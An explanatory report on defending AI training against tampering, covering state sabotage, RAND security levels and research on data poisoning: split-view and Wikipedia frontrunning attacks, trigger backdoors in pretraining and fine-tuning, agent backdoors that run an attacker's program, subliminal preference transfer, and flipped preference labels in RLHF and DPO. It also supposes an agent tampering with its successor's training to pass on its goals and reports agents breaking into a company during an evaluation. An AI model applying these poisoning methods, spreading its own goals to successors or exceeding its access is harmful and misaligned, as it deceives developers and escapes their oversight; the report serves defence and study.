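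AI agents may already have the access of a junior engineer when they write code, judge outputs or produce training data. OpenAI reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. An agent with its own goals might go further and tamper with its successor's training so that the successor shared those goals. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models probably couldn't do this, but expected that to change. The break-in adds a real example of agents gaining access to their argument, but it doesn't show that any agent wants to pass on its values.

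### State sabotage of training

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states will sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one country lasting dominance. The project's owner could dictate terms to everyone else if it succeeds, and would put everyone in danger by losing control of the system. Rivals therefore have reason to act before the project finishes, and Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be much easier than defence. Burying a data centre, for example, could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

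"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that states will hold back from an all-out bid for dominance in AI because each should expect others to disable it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying, then moves through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. Tampering is mostly covert sabotage. An insider might alter weights or training data, or hackers might corrupt the gradients (the adjustments that training makes to the weights) so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states expand their ability to carry out such sabotage, partly to avoid resorting to physical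 attacks. Training runs are unpredictable even without an attack, so sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary failure.

Most of this sabotage targets a model's abilities rather than its values. But a state that can alter a rival's training data could also try to plant a backdoor, which would be more useful to it than making the model perform poorly. Clumsy sabotage could corrupt a model's values unintentionally. In 2019, a sign error at OpenAI produced a fluent model with bad values, and someone who tampered with a reward signal just to waste a rival's money might produce a similar one.

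MAIM can keep the peace only if states can see and damage one another's projects, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats as a main concern. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for foreign governments to monitor and sabotage the work. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they may fail if it later needs fewer.

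Covert sabotage is also a poor warning. If a developer mistakes an attack for a software fault, its government learns nothing about the other side's resolve, and if it mistakes a fault for an attack, its government may retaliate against a country that did nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means and to publicize their readiness to act. That would help with open attacks but do little about attacks that succeed because they look like accidents.

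Banerjee and Aarne disagree with MAIM's claim about the present. They think sabotage is unlikely at current capability levels, because the US and China are not in an urgent race towards general AI and AI is not yet essential to weapons development. They expect the incentive for sabotage to grow as these conditions change. MAIM documents no attack on a training run, so it is best read as an argument about incentives. It still gives a developer of a strategically important model good reason to plan for sabotage by a hostile state.

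### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the most detailed public account of how to defend a model against states. It covers the theft of weights but not data poisoning. It lists 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights and defines five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The classes describe operations rather than groups, so a skilled gang counts as OC2 in an untargeted attack but may count as OC3 in a serious campaign. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a developer needs against the class with the same number, and includes everything from the levels below. The table sorts RAND's measures by whether they also limit tampering, which the report does not do.

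| Level | Operations it should stop | Examples that also limit tampering | Examples aimed mainly at copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, minimal permissions, access logs | Encrypting stored weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Logs of all sensitive interactions, secure software development, supplier reviews | Tracking every copy of the weights |
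| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, integrity checks on machines, insider-threat programme | Software interfaces that make weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Lists of permitted programs, logs protected by hardware | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers | Equalising response times so that they reveal nothing |

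RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, its highest security level, than for the other four. Systems at the lower levels "can likely" stop the relevant attacks, while a developer at SL5 "could plausibly" claim to stop most of them. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also warned that SL2 does not cover insiders, so a developer at that level has little assurance against tampering by the people with the easiest access to its training data.

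Controls on who can log in and what software can run help against both theft and tampering, because an intruder needs access to do either. In Operation Aurora, hackers used targeted phishing to steal trade secrets from Google and other US companies. RAND cites a 2010 *Wired* report that the hackers could also have altered source code.

Limits on outgoing data make it harder to steal a model's weights, but they do almost nothing against tampering. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a thief has to move an enormous file out of the network unnoticed. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiment would take up little more than a megabyte, roughly a millionth as much, and would only have to get in. Developers can't restrict incoming data as tightly, because training requires new data.

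Other measures protect less than one might expect from their names. The integrity checks at SL3 compare a machine with an approved configuration, which could reveal malware but would miss a poisoned dataset that an engineer loaded through the proper channels. Measures against theft can also conflict with measures against tampering. RAND wants few copies of the weights because each one is another target for thieves. For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping several copies in different places, so that altering one need not corrupt the others.

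### Later work on level 5 and integrity

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a task force of AI and security specialists, covers tampering at the highest security level. It includes a model's inputs among the assets to protect because an attacker could use them to plant a backdoor. It is meant for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft treats poisoned training data as malicious code and keeps all outside data in an isolated staging area until it has passed automated screening and human review. Developers also record which detector version screened the data so that they can scan it again when detectors improve.

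These rules depend on a detector that can recognise the poison, and Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The draft's measures for code are stronger. On the most protected machines, AI chips would run only software with an approved digital signature and refuse firmware that the manufacturer had not signed. That would stop an intruder from running an unapproved program, but it would not stop an insider who got a harmful change approved. The draft counts misaligned AI systems as a kind of insider threat. It has no measures specific to them yet, though many of its defences against states should help.

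The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, proposes a US national effort towards the same level. If these plans succeeded, they would weaken MAIM, which depends on projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage. To keep projects vulnerable, Hendrycks and colleagues favour agreements not to fortify large data centres. A developer cannot fully follow both approaches, and one that stays open to deterrent sabotage by a foreign state also stays open to a backdoor from that state.

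Developers also have reason to keep their data filters secret, because an attacker who knows exactly how a filter works can test poisoned text against it until some gets through. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to protecting technical knowledge and identifies 44 ways of obtaining it. Because some knowledge can leak in a brief conversation, Banerjee and Aarne suggest splitting the work on data filters among teams so that few people know the whole system, though they accept that this could make the filters worse.

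### What developers have promised

Developers' public security commitments have focused on who might obtain a model. RAND found in 2024 that frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework linked a model's capabilities to safety requirements, but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. RAND's security levels were meant to help fill that gap, and they deal with theft, so a developer that cites them as its target has promised to protect its models from being stolen. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent levels for integrity.

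Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's head of information security, contributed to the SL5 draft. The draft says contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, so their involvement shows interest but does not commit either company. Both companies have built tests for political bias, which could catch crude propaganda in a model's answers but would probably miss a backdoor.

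Someone judging whether a particular run was protected therefore needs to know, besides the security level, who could add training data or change a grader without a second person's approval. They also need to know whether the model now serving customers has the same hash as the one that passed its tests.

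## Protecting training text from the web and from suppliers

Most of a language model's pretraining text comes from people the developer doesn't know. Organisations such as Common Crawl crawl the web and publish periodic snapshots, which developers filter and mix with other collections such as Wikipedia. Fine-tuning data usually comes from contractors, published datasets or another model. To poison a model by either route, an attacker has to get text collected, get it past the filters and supply enough of it to change the model, and the change has to survive later training. A defender can try to stop the attack at any of these points.

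### How outside text gets in

Early poisoning researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could insert data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could insert it and found two cheap methods.

The first, split-view poisoning, works on datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. The publisher looks at each page once, and everyone who uses the list later downloads the pages again. In the meantime, a domain name may expire, and whoever buys it can put anything at the old address. Later users will then download the new content as if it were the original.

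Carlini and colleagues tested this on popular image datasets. For $60 a year at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought a few expired domains that each dataset linked to, returned only "not found" errors, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. On their own machines, they then replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained an image model on the result. This changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had used the method in a real attack and found none.

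The second method, frontrunning, exploits the timing of snapshots. Wikipedia's editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but the site regularly publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and a bad edit that is live when a snapshot is made stays in it permanently. Wikipedia copied the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when a particular one would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they accept that account bans and limits on rapid editing would reduce the real share.

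Zhang, Rando and colleagues calculated in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that an attacker could control up to 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open model, through Wikipedia alone.

Wikipedia is only one site, and its editors watch it closely. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public discussion features, which let strangers add text to other people's pages across much more of the web. They also introduced HalfLife, a way to estimate whether such text survives crawling and the developer's filtering, a question earlier work had largely ignored. An attacker who posts comments doesn't need to buy a domain, and the text appears on a site that the developer may trust.

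### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoned text as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. If an attack needed 0.1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would have to write 10 billion tokens and get all of them collected.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained separate models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every combination three times,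 for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They measured it by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

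The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens (Banerjee and Aarne's figure of 287,000 is too low for this experiment). That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack worked about equally well even though the share fell by a factor of about 22. If success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed around 5,400 poisoned documents. If 250 were still enough for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0000042% of it, but Souly and colleagues did not train any model on a corpus near that size.

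A fixed number of poisoned documents could be enough because ordinary text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model learned from the poison. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

They found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples the model was trained on mattered much more than their share of the data. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to explain why.

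For fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They fitted this curve to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.034%. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could produce a different equation, so the formula is best treated as a summary of these runs. They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time, whatever the size of the dataset.

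The order of the data mattered more than its quantity. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning and a long run of clean examples followed, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. A developer could get some protection by training on the least trusted data first and the most trusted last. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that nobody knows how well poison survives the phase of high-quality text that many developers now add after pretraining.

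An outsider could plausibly publish 250 documents. But Souly and colleagues say they did not establish whether behaviours more complex than producing gibberish need more data, or whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive realistic later training.

### Which poisons survive later training

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had already tested whether the effects of poisoned text survive later training, using models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, trained the models on it, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization with clean data. The poison consisted of chats between a user and an assistant that taught one of four behaviours: writing gibberish, repeating the user's private prompt, obeying harmful requests, or favouring a chosen answer in certain comparisons. Three of these behaviours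 survived the clean training, but obeying harmful requests did not.

The biased comparisons are the closest of these to a change in values. The researchers picked 50 pairs of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 pairs of facts, and wrote poisoned text that always favoured one side. The models were then more likely to prefer that side on new questions about the same pairs. The bias needed no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asked, which makes it useful to a company selling printers but also easier for a tester to find than a backdoor.

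The result on harmful requests is less reassuring than it seems. Safety training removed the harmful behaviour, but the trigger still often made the models incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, trained on about 5% of the full OLMo dataset, may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour in the first place.

Souly and colleagues also removed most of their language-switching backdoor with later training. Fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In both cases they trained directly against the behaviour they had planted, whereas a real developer would not know what to correct.

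Hu and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a more dangerous backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. All the poison was in the pretraining text. After supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, the trigger could still make the agents download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so they would not have to decide in advance what the backdoor should do.

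One version used a rare string that the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other used a kind of file path that could occur naturally on a target organisation's computers. The second worked far better, and just as well on paths that were not in the poisoned text. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

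| Behaviour planted in pretraining | Poisoned share | Result after clean later training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 0.1% | Survived, in up to 100% of answers | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% | Survived | Zhang and colleagues |
| Repeating a private prompt | 0.1% | Survived | Zhang and colleagues |
| Favouring one product or false fact | 0.1% | Survived, with no trigger needed | Zhang and colleagues |
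| Obeying harmful requests | 0.1% | No measurable effect on safety | Zhang and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's program, ordinary file path | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts (4B model) | Hu and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's program, rare string | 0.1% | 10.5% of prompts (4B model) | Hu and colleagues |
| Running an attacker's program, rare string | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts (4B model, one run) | Hu and colleagues |

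If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure, so the figure doesn't mean that the agent usually obeyed the trigger. The real average could be higher, because some prompts are probably more vulnerable than others. Even 8% would be serious for an agent that sees the trigger many times a day, since the attacker needs only one success.

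How the poison was written made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues had used sample conversations in which a user gives the trigger and the assistant responds badly. When Hu and colleagues tried this with the ordinary file path, it worked on only 3.2% of prompts. The success rate reached 92.7% when they used documents, such as manuals and forum answers, that stated the rule as a fact without showing an assistant following it. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of conversation but does nothing to correct a false belief. This might also explain why safety training, which targets harmful obedience directly, removed it in 2024.

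Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and they almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger.

The attack needed far more than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. A 0.1% share of the corpus was about half a million documents, which Hu and colleagues had a language model write in many styles and on thousands of topics. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string version barely worked. Hu and colleagues did not vary the size of the corpus, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share of the corpus.

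They did find that larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary file path, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable but lacked the resources to check. Their models were smaller than the 13-billion-parameter one that Souly and colleagues poisoned, so no experiment here combines a large model, a harmful behaviour and a full course of later training. The planted behaviour was also a fixed command, so it is still unknown whether poisoned web text can teach an agent to choose its own harmful actions, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program it writes.

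### When reading the data is not enough

A reviewer could in principle recognise a document that states a malicious rule, but other poisoned text may contain nothing recognisable. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a "teacher" model told to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also found it in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

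A short calculation shows how this could happen when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights then come to differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, which produces the trait. Their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with a squared-error loss and learning rate η, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of that change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. Copying the teacher's numbers can therefore move the student towards the trait but not away from it. The calculation is only a rough guide to the cat experiment, because the teacher there got its trait from an instruction, not from different weights.

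The calculation assumes a shared starting point, and the effect does seem to fail without one. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trait almost disappeared when researchers trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by not training on outputs from models related to its own. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, developers who update all the weights face less risk. The GPT results can't show whether the effect depends on LoRA, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

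Draganov and colleagues then built a version that works across model families. They gave a teacher model 52,000 ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset, and told it to answer briefly and to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns linked to the target. A language model that had been told about the attack then checked each remaining answer three times, and they deleted any that it rated even slightly favourable. One surviving answer in the UK dataset converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit.

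Students trained on these answers still favoured the target. The researchers asked each one to name its favourite in 50 differently worded questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named Reagan 74% of the time and Qwen3-14B 96% of the time, while models trained on clean data never did. Both had learned from answers written by Gemma 3, a model from another family, so shared weights cannot explain the result. Slight differences in word choice might carry some of the preference. In one set of answers that a stricter filter removed, for example, a list of party supplies included "bin liners", a British term. But the attack also worked when another model paraphrased every answer, so wording is probably not the whole explanation.

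None of the 11 defences that Draganov and colleagues tried on the data consistently stopped the attack. One was a classifier trained on examples of the poison to sort answers into five groups, one clean and four poisoned. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers also made a version that needs a password to activate the preference, and their strongest defences did not stop it.

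The attack has limits that matter for a defender:

- It depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. In most of the experiments, every example was poisoned.
- It works best with open-ended prompts such as requests for a story. In one test, 5,000 very open-ended examples made the student name the target more than half the time, while 5,000 moderately open-ended ones stayed below 20%.
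- Results vary by model and target. Gemma 4 named Reagan only 6% of the time but Catholicism 38% of the time. GPT-4.1 could not produce effective data in favour of Stalin, perhaps because it would not play the part.

Phantom Transfer may depend on the percentage of poisoned data because clean answers push the model back towards its usual preferences. Clean text doesn't counteract the gibberish backdoor in this way, because it doesn't contain the trigger. A company that supplies most of a developer's fine-tuning data is therefore much better placed to use Phantom Transfer than an outsider who posts on the web. However, a model that prefers Reagan in questions about favourites is very different from an agent that secretly works for someone, and the experiment did not test whether the preference affects decisions.

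### Snapshots and hashes

A fixed snapshot stores the data itself instead of a list of web addresses. It stops split-view poisoning, because nobody has to download the pages again, and it lets investigators see later what the model trained on. Copyright, privacy and storage costs prevent many dataset publishers from sharing such copies. A snapshot also preserves any poisoned data already in the pages when they were copied.

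For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how the site makes its copies. The first is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 89.5% of them if editors take an average of two and a half hours to find vandalism and the attacker doesn't put it back. The second is to hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. A day is long enough for English Wikipedia's editors to catch about 90% of the edits they eventually reverse, compared with 50% in five minutes. Neither change would help much with articles that few people watch, or with edits that look legitimate to a human editor.

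If a publisher can share only web addresses, downloaders can stop split-view poisoning completely by discarding every item that doesn't match its recorded hash, but they also lose a lot of good data. When Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many websites had probably just resized or recompressed their pictures. Looser hashes that ignore small changes would keep more of the data, but an attacker can design a malicious image that still matches.

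Hashes also help only if somebody checks them. Two of the older datasets already had hashes, but most of the popular download programs ignored them. Six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers, but three newer ones were released without them. Developers still need storage controls to protect the downloaded copy.

### Source limits, deduplication and filtering

A developer can limit how much text it takes from any one source. If it allows a million tokens per web domain in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker who needs 0.1% of the corpus would have to run 10,000 domains, but one who needs only 420,000 tokens could fit them all on a single site. Source limits are therefore a good defence against poisoning that requires a fixed share of the corpus, but a weak one when the attacker needs only a fixed number of tokens. They are also hard to apply to sites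 with many authors, and an attacker could stay under every site's limit by spreading comments across thousands of other people's pages.

The same idea should work better for purchased data. If no supplier provides more than a tenth of the fine-tuning examples, one supplier would struggle to reach the proportions of poisoned data that Phantom Transfer used. But Souly and colleagues planted triggered backdoors during fine-tuning with a few dozen examples, and a supplier providing a tenth of a large dataset could easily include that many.

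Deduplication removes identical and near-identical documents, so an attacker can't fill the training text with thousands of copies of one page. It would probably miss the poison in the main experiments, because Souly and colleagues gave each document a different opening and different gibberish, and Hu and colleagues generated theirs from varied topics and styles. Searching for a rare string that recurs in otherwise unrelated documents might catch some triggers, but not one that is an ordinary file path.

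Developers can filter training text by its content. Zhang and colleagues expect that a filter for improbable text could catch gibberish, and that a toxicity filter could catch some examples of a model obeying harmful requests. They think most filters would miss the biased product comparisons, which are in plain English and contain nothing offensive. Developers may also exempt sources they trust from filtering. The builders of OLMo's dataset, for example, did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity.

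An imperfect filter can still help. One that removed 60% of 250 gibberish documents would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues nevertheless argue that filters would need to catch nearly all the poisoned data, because an attack needs so little of it and the same share of poisoned data works better on larger models.

False alarms matter less if the developer deletes whatever the filter flags. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would delete about 10 million good documents to remove 990 bad ones. The developer would hardly miss the good documents, but people could not review the deletions to find out whether someone had poisoned the corpus, because only about one in 10,000 deleted documents would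 be poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training data, at several different rates, and see which ones survive in the finished model. This would replace guesses based on small models with a measurement from the developer's own pipeline, though it wouldn't find an attacker's poison. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to screen commands before they run and to require approval for risky ones. This works whatever the trigger is, but only for harmful actions that the screening can detect.

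### Contracts and audits for suppliers

A developer that buys data can ask the supplier for evidence that web pages don't provide. A contract could require the supplier to name the people or models that wrote each batch, keep the full instructions given to any model, report security breaches, and let the developer inspect its records. Those instructions would expose the Phantom Transfer attack, because the teacher model's instruction to love the target is explicit, while its effect on the answers is hard to see. But a dishonest supplier could falsify the records, and an honest one might not know that an employee had changed an instruction.

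In a stronger audit, the developer could take a random sample of the supplier's prompts, generate new answers with the model named in the contract, and compare a model trained on those answers with one trained on the supplier's. In Phantom Transfer the poison is in the answers, so a developer that buys only the prompts and generates the answers with a model it trusts should avoid this particular attack. It would have to pay for the extra computing and rely on that model instead of the supplier. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with checks on the dataset as a whole and tests of the trained model.

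In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, published similar voluntary recommendations in *AI Data Security*. It covers split-view poisoning and frontrunning, and advises organisations to track where data came from, check hashes, digitally sign revisions, and seek assurances from suppliers. Hashes and signatures cannot reveal poison that a supplier added before signing, so the developer also needs the right to see how the supplier made the data.

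## Protecting preference labels and reward models

A developer can audit the companies that supply preference labels as it would any other data supplier, but a false label is harder to recognise than a false document. Both answers in a comparison may be exactly what the model wrote, with only the preference between them reversed. The reward model then learns to score the worse answer higher, and the policy learns to write answers like it. To change the finished model, an attacker needs enough false labels to affect the training of both the reward model and the policy.

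A dishonest annotator can enter a false label, or somebody can change an honest one afterwards. Annotators might not notice the change even if they were shown the altered label. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to compare pairs of chatbot answers. In four of each worker's 20 comparisons, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. The workers noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, and about a fifth of the justifications drew on the content of the swapped answer. The page showed one answer at a time, which made swaps easier to miss than on a platform that shows both. Still, asking annotators to confirm their recorded choices looks like a weak check against tampering.

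### Random flips and chosen flips

Suppose honest judges prefer the better of two answers with probability p, and somebody flips a random fraction s of the labels. The records then favour the better answer with probability

p′ = (1 − s) · p + s · (1 − p).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model with enough data learns a margin of log(p′/(1 − p′)) between the two scores. The table shows the result for a true preference of 0.9. Its last column gives exp(margin/β) with β = 0.5, the factor by which the best possible policy would multiply the odds of the better answer.

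| Labels flipped at random | Learned preference | Learned margin | Increase in the odds of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 2.20 | 81 times |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 21 times |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 8 times |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 4 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | None |

If preference labels are flipped at random, the better answer still scores higher until half the labels are false, so a test that only checks which answer scores higher would miss the problem. The flips weaken the training and leave the policy closer to its starting checkpoint. The developer could compensate by lowering β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from that checkpoint, but that would also magnify the reward model's other errors. Flips also make limited data less informative. When two answers are close in quality, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels to learn the same preference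 if 20% are false, and about six times as many if 30% are.

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can reverse a preference with far fewer flips than one who flips labels at random. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern one political party, and 900 of those favour the fairer answer. Flipping 800 of the 900, or 0.8% of the dataset, changes the learned preference on that subject from 0.9 to 0.1 and the margin from +2.20 to −2.20. The same number of flips scattered at random across the dataset would lower a margin of 2.20 to 2.13.

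A backdoor can be cheaper still, because no honest label contradicts what the false ones teach about the trigger.

### From the reward model to the policy

Most experiments on poisoned preferences date from 2023 to 2025 and used models that are now old and have at most 14 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator who wanted a trigger that would make a model obey any harmful request. They used about 42,500 public comparisons in which Anthropic's annotators had picked the less harmful answer. In a small share of these, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels.

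The reward model was easy to corrupt. A clean 7-billion-parameter model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. After the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the data (212 conversations), that figure fell to 42.5% with the trigger but was 74.5% without it, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the poisoning.

The policy was much harder to corrupt, partly because the attacker can neither write nor label the answers used in reinforcement learning. For policies with both 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when the researchers poisoned 5% of the data, about 2,100 conversations.

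The reward model's accuracy suggests another reason. At 0.5% poisoning, its accuracy was 42.5%, which is close to guessing, so it had mostly lost its preference for safe answers and had only a slight preference for harmful ones. The trigger also appeared in just one training prompt in 200, and the policy could earn a reward for harm only if it happened to give a harmful reply. At 5% poisoning, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in 72% of triggered pairs, and the trigger appeared ten times as often.

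The 5% threshold depends on how the developer trains and which prompts are poisoned. When Rando and Tramèr ran reinforcement learning over the prompts twice, 3% was enough for a weaker backdoor. Poisoning 3% was also enough when they targeted only prompts about murder, although the backdoor then worked poorly on other subjects. They assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. Using fresh prompts would probably stop this attack, because the policy would never see the trigger during training.

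### Direct preference optimization

DPO trains the policy directly on the labels, so a false label can affect the policy in only one round of training. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran a similar backdoor attack on the same Anthropic data with three open models of about 7 billion parameters. They first trained a model on clean data, then poisoned the comparisons on which it most strongly favoured the honest choice.

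When a selected 0.5% of the data was poisoned, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's triggered answers at 3.42 out of 5 after five passes through the data. The rating was 3.43 with a random 4% poisoned and 2.26 with a random 0.5%. By a second measure, based on a clean reward model, the selected 0.5% was somewhat less effective than the random 4%. Rando and Tramèr had earlier tried a similar selection with reinforcement learning, and it made little difference to the reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning's two rounds of training protect against efficient attacks.

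An ordinary annotator could not easily pick the best comparisons to poison, because that requires the dataset and a model trained on a clean copy of it. An employee or a labelling company might have both. The best comparisons also depend on the model being trained. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, while Llama 2's list had almost nothing in common with the others. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train therefore loses much of the advantage of choosing comparisons this way.

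Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the labels to make the model generally harmful without a trigger, even when they chose which labels to flip. They consider that impractical for a real attacker. The political party example above needed far fewer flips because the attacker wanted to change the model's behavior on only one subject.

### Subtler aims

An attacker may want to bias a model without making it less safe. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to make a safety-trained model write longer answers, which would cost more for customers who pay by the token. Their method, RankPoison, finds comparisons in which annotators preferred the shorter answer. It excludes those where reversing the preference label would most damage safety, then selects the comparisons with the largest difference in length from the rest and reverses their labels.

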